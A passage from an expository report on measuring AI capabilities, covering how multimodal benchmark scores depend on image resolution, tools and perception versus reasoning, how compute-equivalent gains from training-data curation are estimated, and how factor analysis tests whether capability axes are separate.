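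A simpler method is to turn the whole question into an image of text. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), this lowered accuracy by an average of 15.2 points across 18 models on questions with no other images. The drop could come from misreading the words or from reasoning less well after reading them. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) separates the two by adding a third condition, in which the model copies out the text from the image and then answers from its own copy. If a model scored 80% on the original text, 78% on its own copy and 65% directly from the image, misreading would account for 2 points of the loss, and the other 13 would come from how the model reasons when the question is an image.

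*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers an explanation for losses of the second kind. Models are far less likely to work step by step when a question is presented as an image. A developer could raise the benchmark score by training the model to work step by step on these questions, without improving its vision.

### Changing the resolution

Lowering an image's resolution shows how much detail a benchmark requires. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested three models on optimisation problems presented with images. Their average accuracy was 16.1% at full size, 15.6% at 60% of the original width and height, 11.0% at 40% and 2.4% at 20%. In *VisualDeltas* (2026), a small Qwen model's score stayed at about 67% down to 40% of the original resolution and fell to 33.4% at 10%. On both tests, the original images had more detail than the models needed, so a higher input limit would probably not have raised the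 scores. If a score hardly falls when the image is too blurred to read, the model isn't using the image.

The size limit matters for images with fine detail because services shrink anything larger before the model receives it. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the maximum to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, allowing more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. Vohra and Xu measured the effect in *Know When to Zoom* (2026), using random five-character codes printed at different sizes on a plain background. They ran the newer Claude models under both the old and the new limits. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half of the codes correctly.

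| Long side of the image | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pixels | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 2,048 pixels | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 4,096 pixels | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| 8,000 pixels | 21.3 | 12.0 |

On the largest image, the new limit let the same model read letters little more than half as tall as the smallest it could read under the old one. On the smallest image, the limit made almost no difference. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 on dense screenshots therefore combines the effect of the extra pixels with any improvement in the model itself, which is not a problem with small pictures. To separate the two effects, testers can shrink the images to the old limit before giving them to the newer model. If the older model scores 60%, and the newer one scores 65% on the shrunken images and 75% on the full ones, then 10 of the 15 points come from resolution.

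Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photos. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% at OpenAI's default setting and 83.7% when they cut each photo into as many as nine tiles. The default setting rejects very large images, and each rejected photo counted as a wrong answer, which explains much of the lower score. Tiling raised the scores of Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points.

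### Separating perception from reasoning

Images can add more to a model's score even if the model has not become better at seeing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about images, with and without the images. Training without images still produced 57% of the benchmark gain. It raised accuracy by 13.7 points on tests with images but by only 4.4 points on tests without them, so the gap between the two grew. This training probably made the models better at reasoning about what they could already see.

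A tester can separate the two kinds of error by replacing the image with an accurate description and running the question again. If the model now succeeds, the original error was in perception, and if it still fails, the problem is its reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) did this for physics and geometry problems, using verified descriptions of the diagrams. Models then solved a substantial fraction, but not all, of the problems they had failed. The writer of the description shouldn't see the question, because they might mention only the relevant angle and so do part of the reasoning for the model. For puzzles with several images, *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) has the model describe each image separately, so that the descriptions can't reveal the pattern connecting the images.

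Some researchers instead read the failed answers and assign each a cause. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to inferring things the image doesn't show, such as a person's motives, and 5% to reasoning. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures, *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) traced 51.3% of one small model's errors to perception. These shares depend on how the categories are defined. Guo and colleagues counted misjudging whether an object would fit in a space as a perception failure, but others might call it a failure of spatial reasoning. Replacing the image with a description gives stronger evidence, because it changes the input and measures the result.

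### Charts, documents and screens

Anthropic reported results on four multimodal tests in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, including Chartography, BenchCAD and GDP.pdf. In Chartography, the model reads values from 100 specialised types of chart, such as wind roses and survival curves. In BenchCAD, it writes code that reproduces the shape of a mechanical part from pictures. The BenchCAD score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. GDP.pdf tests models on professional documents, and GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on it.

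| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| | Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| | Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% |
| BenchCAD | Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| GDP.pdf | Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| | Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| | Mythos 5 | 81.8% | 87.3% |

The tools let the model crop the image and analyse it with code. On Chartography, they raise Opus 5's score by more than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If one developer reports scores with tools and another reports scores without them, a reader could mistake the benefit of the tools for better vision. Tools can also change how models rank. On BenchCAD, Mythos 5 scores slightly higher than Opus 5 without tools but far lower with them, perhaps because Opus 5 is better at checking its own drawings. Scores without tools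 are the better basis for forecasting visual ability, while forecasts of finished work need scores with tools.

Anthropic's GDP.pdf scores cannot be compared with the 33.2% that Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports the average share of criteria that an answer meets, while Artificial Analysis credits only answers that meet all of them. Anthropic also found that its software had been cutting off long documents unnecessarily. Its scores rose significantly after it fixed this, with no change to the models.

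In the fourth test, OSWorld 2.0, the model operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard for up to 500 steps. Opus 5 succeeded on its first attempt at 70.6% of the tasks. A failure may come from misreading a button, planning badly or running out of steps, so the score depends on both vision and long agentic work.

### Where people still do better

People are still far ahead on the quick judgements that Guo and colleagues tested.

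| | Overall | Images | Videos | Physical and spatial | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, blind | 6.6% | 2.4% | 11.7% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The benchmark exaggerates the human lead somewhat because reviewers kept only questions whose answers they all agreed on. That selection alone can't explain a gap of almost 40 points. Social questions were the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models.

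Tools help here too, but not with every kind of mistake. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it ran in Claude Code and could inspect the images repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Across the four combinations of model and harness that Guo and colleagues tried, failures from missed cues fell from 154 to 110. Cropping a flat picture doesn't recover its depth, and failures in which a model mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects lined up in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101.

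The gap may close quickly. Scores rose from 31.2% for GPT-6 Sol to 46.6% for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 30.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 44.6% for Opus 5.5.

Models have caught up with many experts on exam-style questions with images. Yue and colleagues estimated that human experts would score between 73% and 85% on MMMU-Pro, based on results from the older MMMU rather than new tests of people. Gemini 3 Pro's 81% is within that range, but its score includes questions it could answer without the image, so the result doesn't show that the model interprets images as well as an expert.

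### Video and audio

Testers usually check video less thoroughly than still images, and audio least thoroughly of all. All four multimodal tests in the Opus 5 system card use images, documents or screens, not video or sound. Guo and colleagues tested video but removed the soundtrack from every clip. The definition of AGI from Hendrycks and colleagues is an exception, since it gives hearing a tenth of the total score.

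Video benchmarks can have the same shortcuts as image benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues tested models on both kinds, including the video benchmarks Video-MME and Video-MMMU. On every benchmark, models kept on average at least 60% of their score with the images or video removed, although some of that came from lucky guesses.

The number of frames affects video scores much as resolution affects image scores. Guo and colleagues gave models between 10 and 500 frames per clip, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher with 500 than with 10. In their main comparison, some models received the original video file and others only sampled frames, so the input may explain part of the difference in scores. If a model does as well with one frame as with the whole clip, its score is not evidence that it can follow events over time.

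The same checks would work for audio. A tester can withhold the recording, add noise to it, or replace it with a transcript. If a model scores as high with the transcript as with the recording, the questions require understanding the words but not the tone of voice or the background sounds. A transcript is therefore the right comparison when testing meeting summaries, but a test of whether a model can tell if a speaker sounds angry needs questions that can't be answered from the transcript.

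### Accepting images and using them

A sceptic could object that multimodality isn't an axis of ability, because developers decide when their products accept images, and they base that decision on business plans, costs and safety reviews rather than ability.

A model that accepts images can use them well on some tasks and barely benefit from them on others. The models in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* could accept several images at once, but on eight tasks that required comparing images they scored 39.6%, versus 37.8% without seeing the images. Nearly half of their responses contained no usable answer. The models had been trained only on single images. Vision did help on some single-image tasks, adding 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on judging depth.

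But ability varies widely among models that accept the same inputs. All 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested take images, and their scores on the image questions range from 23.3% to 55.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both do too, yet images contributed about twice as much to the newer model's MMMU-Pro score as to the older model's. A launch date cannot explain either difference. A forecaster can measure progress on this axis by recording when the image's contribution passes a fixed level on a fixed test, with the resolution and tools held constant.

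## Measuring the effect of training data curation

Researchers measure the effect of training data by comparing two models that are alike except for their data, because they can't remove the data from a finished model the way they can turn off a tool or withhold an image. Many then estimate how much more computing power the model with worse data would have needed to match the other, which expresses the gain from better data as an equivalent increase in computing power.

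### Converting points into compute

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard language model, the total is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a change is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

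1. Train a model with compute C without the change, and record its score.
2. Train a model with the same compute and the change, and record its higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the change would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

Step 3 needs a curve of score against compute. If the score rises by s points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the change adds g points, then

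CEG = 10^(g/s)

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, Epoch AI, 2025) gives slopes for two benchmarks. We can use each slope to estimate how much more training compute would match a six-point gain from better data.

| Benchmark | Points per tenfold compute | Calculation | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 10^(6/12) | 3.2 |
| MATH Level 5 | 17 | 10^(6/17) | 2.3 |

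A six-point gain corresponds to a larger increase in compute on GPQA Diamond because scores there rise more slowly with compute. The GPQA slope holds only above about 10²⁴ FLOP, since most smaller models score near chance, and it must flatten as scores approach 100%. The MATH trend is much noisier. Both slopes also come from comparing different companies' models, and newer models tend to use better methods as well as more compute. If compute alone added only 8 points per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond, a six-point gain there would correspond to 5.6 times the compute.

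Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the slope in their own experiment, but they have to use the compute efficiently. A team at Apple tested data filters in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0% on ten benchmarks after 140 billion tokens of unfiltered data and 63.3% after 1.4 trillion. The team's filter raised the score of the shorter run to 62.3%. With a slope of 7.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, the CEG is 10^(6.3/7.3), or about 7. This is too high, because training a larger model with ten times the compute would have raised the score more than training the same model for longer. When the team fitted curves to more than 500 models and compared the best combination of size and tokens for each amount of compute, the CEG was 4.7.

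### A common unit for different improvements

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements that researchers had reported on different benchmarks. They looked at changes developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and sorted them into five types.

| Type | Example | Estimated CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates; no gain in translation |
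| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark |
| Solution selection | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark |
| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned science and maths text | About 5 on science and technical benchmarks; over 67 on maths |

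Most of the gains they estimated were above 5, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original compute.

These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched published results for cases in which a small model with the change beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, for example, used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and outscored GPT-3, which used 3.1 × 10²³, so they put its CEG above 20. But the two models learned from different data, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure and more in the overall pattern. They also warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a change as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help with many tasks. The CEG isn't meaningful for tasks a model can't do at all without the change.

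Epoch AI applied the measure to reasoning models in 2025. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and found that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other benchmarks and for a pair of Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. About half the gain for the Claude models came from the training and half from thinking longer before answering, so the figure depends on the token budget. Epoch AI also had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

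### Experiments on each step of curation

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers remove repeated pages (deduplication), discard pages that seem low-quality (quality filtering), decide how much text to take from each kind of source (domain mixing), and sometimes have a language model rewrite pages or write new ones (synthetic rewriting).

In 2024, the DataComp-LM project gave researchers a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens and standard training recipes, so they could vary the data and keep the rest fixed. Its filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1% of the pool. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for this dataset, while most older web datasets in its comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

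Quality filtering has the clearest recent results. An Apple team's method, BETR, ranks web pages by how closely they resemble example questions from chosen benchmarks, then keeps the top-ranked pages that make up 10% of the tokens. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks.

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
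| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% |
| BETR, aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 65.0% |
| BETR, aimed at the ten benchmarks | 66.5% |

In the fitted curves, BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks had a CEG of 4.7 over no filter and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline. Filtering with DCLM-Baseline was therefore equivalent to using about 2.6 times the compute with no filter (4.7 / 1.8). The unfiltered pool had already been cleaned, so these figures exclude the benefit of that cleaning.

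Filters seem to help mainly by removing bad pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using small, high-quality collections to train the filter rather than the model, because these collections lack diversity.

Deduplication is harder to isolate because dataset builders usually combine it with other steps. The Apple team repeated its experiment on Nemotron-CC, a dataset whose builders removed near-duplicates and added 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, for a total of 6.3 trillion. Without further filtering, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data scored 64.9%, 1.6 points more than when trained on the first pool. The difference could come from the deduplication, the rewriting or other processing of the pages. Training a third model on Nemotron-CC without its rewritten text would help separate these effects.

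The reported gains from synthetic rewriting are large. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), a post on the Hugging Face site, cites 7.7 times faster training for BeyondWeb, a synthetic dataset. It cites a similar gain from filtering alone, since training on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, takes about one eighth of the tokens. These headline figures come from separate projects, so they don't show which method is better.

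Compute-equivalent gains for synthetic data also tend to leave out the compute used to train the model that generated the data. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of about 33 times. But training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. The saving helps a company that wants a cheap copy of an existing model, but not one that is trying to build a better model than any that exists.

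The measured effect of domain mixing depends heavily on the test. When the Apple team selected web pages that resembled code from GitHub, the average score on the ten benchmarks fell from 56.0% to 52.3%. Selecting pages that resembled maths exercises raised it to 60.4%. None of the ten benchmarks tests coding, so the drop is not evidence that code is poor training data.

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on seven public datasets and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and code, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han expect The Pile to do better at larger scales because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens.

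### Looser filters for larger budgets

Developers with more compute need more text, but a strict filter leaves less of it. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues found that the best filter for models that link images with text becomes less strict as the compute budget grows. The Apple team found the same for language models. Keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, while keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³ FLOP, a budget beyond the range of the team's fitted curves.

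In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter training data at all. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, repeating the data many times. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a test text, on three collections of cleaner text.

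On the smallest sample, Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. The unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute, but it overtook all five filtered versions only in models with at least 330 million parameters, and only after long training. When they added web pages with the words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than with the original sample alone, except at the largest amount they tried.

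The setup puts strict filters at a disadvantage because the strictest one left only about 14 million tokens (2.1% of 670 million), so the models trained on the same text many times. Developers who filter the whole archive have trillions of tokens left. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full 240-trillion-token pool, training on unfiltered data could beat using a standard filter from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 17 million times the compute of the Apple team's 7-billion-parameter runs on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the projection is a long extrapolation, and filters remain useful well below that level of compute.

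A filter's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on how much compute is used for training. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score by 10 points when it is trained on unfiltered data and by 8 points when it is trained on filtered data. The filter's CEG then falls as compute increases.

| Compute | Unfiltered | Filtered | CEG of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 34 | 40 | 4.0 |
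| 100× | 54 | 56 | 1.6 |
| 1,000× | 64 | 64 | 1.0 |
| 10,000× | 74 | 72 | 0.6 |

A researcher who tested only at the smallest budget would report a fourfold gain, but a developer who relied on that figure at 10,000 times the compute would end up with a worse model.

However, a shrinking gain in points doesn't by itself show that the CEG is falling. BETR added 6.3 points with 140 billion training tokens and 3.2 points with 1.4 trillion. Extra compute also adds fewer points at higher scores, so the smaller gain could still take as much extra compute to match. To tell whether the CEG is falling, researchers need the whole curve of score against compute for both datasets.

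### Data that resembles the test

BETR's CEG of 4.7 is an average over ten benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC, the Apple team found a CEG of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The same filter could therefore look nearly six times as valuable in a paper that reported only ARC-Easy as in one that reported only Winogrande.

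Choosing data to suit a test can make a model worse at other things. The team also tested its 7-billion-parameter models on the 39 other benchmarks.

| Filter | Ten benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Compared with DCLM-Baseline, curating the training data to target the ten benchmarks raised the average score on them by 1.7 points but lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 2.1 points. Someone who saw only the results for the ten targeted benchmarks would conclude that the model had become more capable in general.

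Matching the training data to a single benchmark had a stronger effect. A model trained on data resembling PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, scored 27.0% on MMLU's exam-style questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The same kind of model scored 53.0% when trained on data resembling MMLU.

Selecting pages with the benchmarks' public training questions gave an average of 62.3%, and selecting them with the test questions gave 62.4%, so leaked answers don't explain these gains. The models had learned more about the subjects on the test, which is real knowledge but narrower than one would infer from the score. Removing test questions from the training data, the usual safeguard against contamination, would not correct for this.

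Other filters have a milder form of the same problem, because their designers try several versions and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. CEG is more reliable when measured on benchmarks that nobody consulted while choosing the data. Testing whether data for one skill improves another requires separate experiments.

### Combining several improvements

Combining two data curation changes often gives less than the product of their separate gains, because the changes can solve the same problem. If one change is equivalent to tripling the training compute and another to doubling it, using both is often equivalent to less than a sixfold increase. For instance, a quality filter and a deduplication step may remove the same spam pages, which leaves less for the second step to do.

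Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from separate improvements to model design and training methods multiply when the improvements are combined. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

The figures from Patel and Han show the same pattern for data and models. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every run used the same tokenizer and context length, and they tuned the learning rate, which controls how fast a model changes during training. At the largest budget, the newest data had a CEG of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest model recipe had a CEG of 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but they measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years (1.57⁶).

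They also describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because a model with a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variance in scores. That analysis covers scores at a single budget, with one run per combination. Even if the effects on scores are independent, CEGs may not multiply, because the amount of compute equivalent to one point of score can change along the curve.

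### How much of algorithmic progress is better data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which includes better data and anything else that lets a developer reach the same score with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16 to 60 times per year for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after the main training. Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10 times per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

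In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of this progress comes from data. He pointed out that Qwen3, a strong open model, has almost the same design as the much weaker Llama 2, and attributed the improvement to developers replacing mostly uncurated web pages with text made for the tasks they wanted models to do. He offered no detailed evidence but proposed testing this by training old and new model recipes on both old and new data.

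Patel and Han's experiment found a larger compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for data, at 12.0, than for models, at 3.7. The figure for models is plausible, since *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a CEG of about 3.5 for three design improvements together, in a 165-million-parameter model with the data held fixed.

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the progress differently. Before 2017, language models used a design called the LSTM. Its successor, the transformer, has an advantage that grows with compute, so training larger transformers looks like algorithmic progress when the baseline is an LSTM. They estimate that this switch was equivalent to a 352-fold increase in compute at the scale of 2023 models, and that a better balance between model size and data was equivalent to a further 3.7-fold increase. All the improvements they count amount to a 3,360-fold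 increase, compared with the 22,000-fold increase that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The remaining factor of 6.5 could include better data. The explanation from Gundlach and colleagues relies on a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

These gains combine by multiplication, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

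share of data = log(CEG of data) / log(total CEG)

| Source | Comparison | Total CEG | CEG of data | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000 | At most 3 | At most 11% |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | GPT-2 and a recent model of equal ability | About 100 | 8 | 45% |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and datasets, 2019–2025 | 15 | 4 to 12 | 52–92% |

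Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments; they took the first figure for data from other researchers' work and call it highly uncertain. The second figure is a guess from a 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, about why a small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the cost. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the reduction is about 100-fold, and some of that comes from using the hardware more efficiently rather than from using fewer operations.

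Data's share of the gain in Patel and Han ranges from 52% to 92% because the gains from better data and a better model recipe don't multiply. Improving the data first gives a 12-fold gain out of the total 15-fold gain, or 92% on a logarithmic scale. Improving the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain, and better data then adds only a further factor of 4, or 52%. Neither order is more correct, so the experiment doesn't determine a single share for data.

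Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, as did the study whose total they were trying to explain. A commenter in *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data* objected that better data may improve task performance more than it improves loss on a fixed collection of text. Patel and Han measured task scores, but they used easy questions that are well matched to the educational web pages recent filters tend to keep. A coding test could produce very different results.

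The baselines also differ. GPT-2, the oldest recipe Patel and Han tested, was already a transformer. Their figure for models therefore excludes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which is the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues count.

Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. They acknowledge that filtering might matter less for larger models, and that better designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Their result is good evidence that data drove most of the progress since 2019 in small models on general-knowledge questions, but weak evidence about the largest models.

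However, Patel and Han tested only public datasets, most of them drawn from the same web archive. They left out synthetic text, text by paid experts and the practice tasks that companies build for reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by model designs whose advantage depends on scale.

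Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of data curation, because the models differ in too many other ways. In the forum discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one participant observed that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched Pythia, from 2023, on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. He took this as a sign of unpublished algorithmic differences. Another replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books as Pythia's.

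The companies with the largest models could run the crossed experiment on their own data, but they do not publish that data. Outsiders can see some of the spending. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of training data, at about $1 billion each in 2025, most of it from AI developers. This suggests that developers expect better data to be worth the cost, but outsiders can't convert a budget into a CEG without knowing how the models would have scored on the old data.

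## Testing whether the axes are statistically separate

Tests of tool use, long context and vision look different but could measure the same underlying ability. Researchers check this by comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks. If a single ability determined every score, a model's rank on one benchmark would predict its rank on all the others, apart from chance. If the abilities were unrelated, a model's tool-use score would not help predict its vision score. Real scores are much closer to the first case, but release dates, model sizes and the choice of tests can also produce that pattern.

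### From a table of scores to components

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Each axis needs at least two benchmarks, because with only one the analyst can't tell an ability specific to that axis from the quirks of a single test.

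Suppose there are two maths tests and two image tests. Scores on tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and scores on tests of different kinds at 0.6. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the scores with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later one captures as much as it can of the rest. Analysts usually rescale the scores on each test to a variance of 1, so the total variance for these four tests is 4.

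| Component | Weights | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four tests count equally | 1 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | Maths tests count for, image tests against | 1 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 15% |
| 3 and 4 | One test against the other of its kind | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 each | 5% each |

The first component measures how good a model is overall, and the second whether it is better at maths or at images.

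Even random numbers produce a largest component, so analysts use parallel analysis, which compares their results with random data of the same shape. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shuffled the scores of 22 models on four benchmarks 10,000 times. The first component's variance stayed below 1.81 in 95% of the shuffles, so a larger variance is unlikely to be due to chance.

Parallel analysis is much less reliable for the second component, because a strong first component can leave too little variance for any other to pass. In the example, the second component has a variance of 0.6. Random data would give every component a variance of about 1 even with unlimited models, so the second component could never pass, even though the difference between maths and images is real.

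PCA summarises all the variation in the scores, including noise, whereas factor analysis models only what the benchmarks share. It treats each score as a loading times a hidden factor, plus a part specific to that benchmark. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor, they should correlate at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst doesn't say in advance which benchmarks belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies a structure first, such as one factor for maths and another for images, and checks how well the correlations it implies match the observed ones.

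### A general component and a smaller one linked to Claude

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Categories therefore matter, but not much. (The long-context abilities in ATLAS correlated at only 0.64 on average, although they supposedly belong to one axis.)

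Even with a correlation of 0.68, a model can be much stronger in one category than in another. The correlation accounts for 46% of the variance (0.68²), and knowing a model's result in one category reduces the typical error in predicting its result in another by only about 27%. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five models, and two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

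In Greg Burnham's component analysis for Epoch AI, the first component captured about half of the variance. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and the weights are fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 among the 12 that matter most. The second component was only borderline when compared with random data. Its largest weights are listed below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
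|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. The component doesn't cleanly separate tool use from vision, because an agent on a desktop also has to read the screen. It seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on more than a split between those two abilities. Burnham takes it as a bit of evidence for the contingent explanation, in which developers have to work on each ability separately.

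A similar pattern appears in Epoch AI's separate indices for software engineering and maths, where most Claude generations scored higher in software than their general score. *AI in math* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 in September, with 170 in maths and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general score (164) but a higher software score (167). Gaps of a few points could be noise, so the consistency across Claude generations is stronger evidence than any single gap.

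These indices can't show whether maths and software are improving at different rates. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks in one domain. Suppose general capability rises by one unit a year, while log-odds rise by 2 a year on maths tests and by 1 on software tests. The general fit would give the maths tests a slope of 2 and the software tests a slope of 1. Since a domain index divides the gain in log-odds by the slope, both indices would rise by one unit a year. The indices can still show that a model is unusually good at maths for its general level.

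### One factor or several

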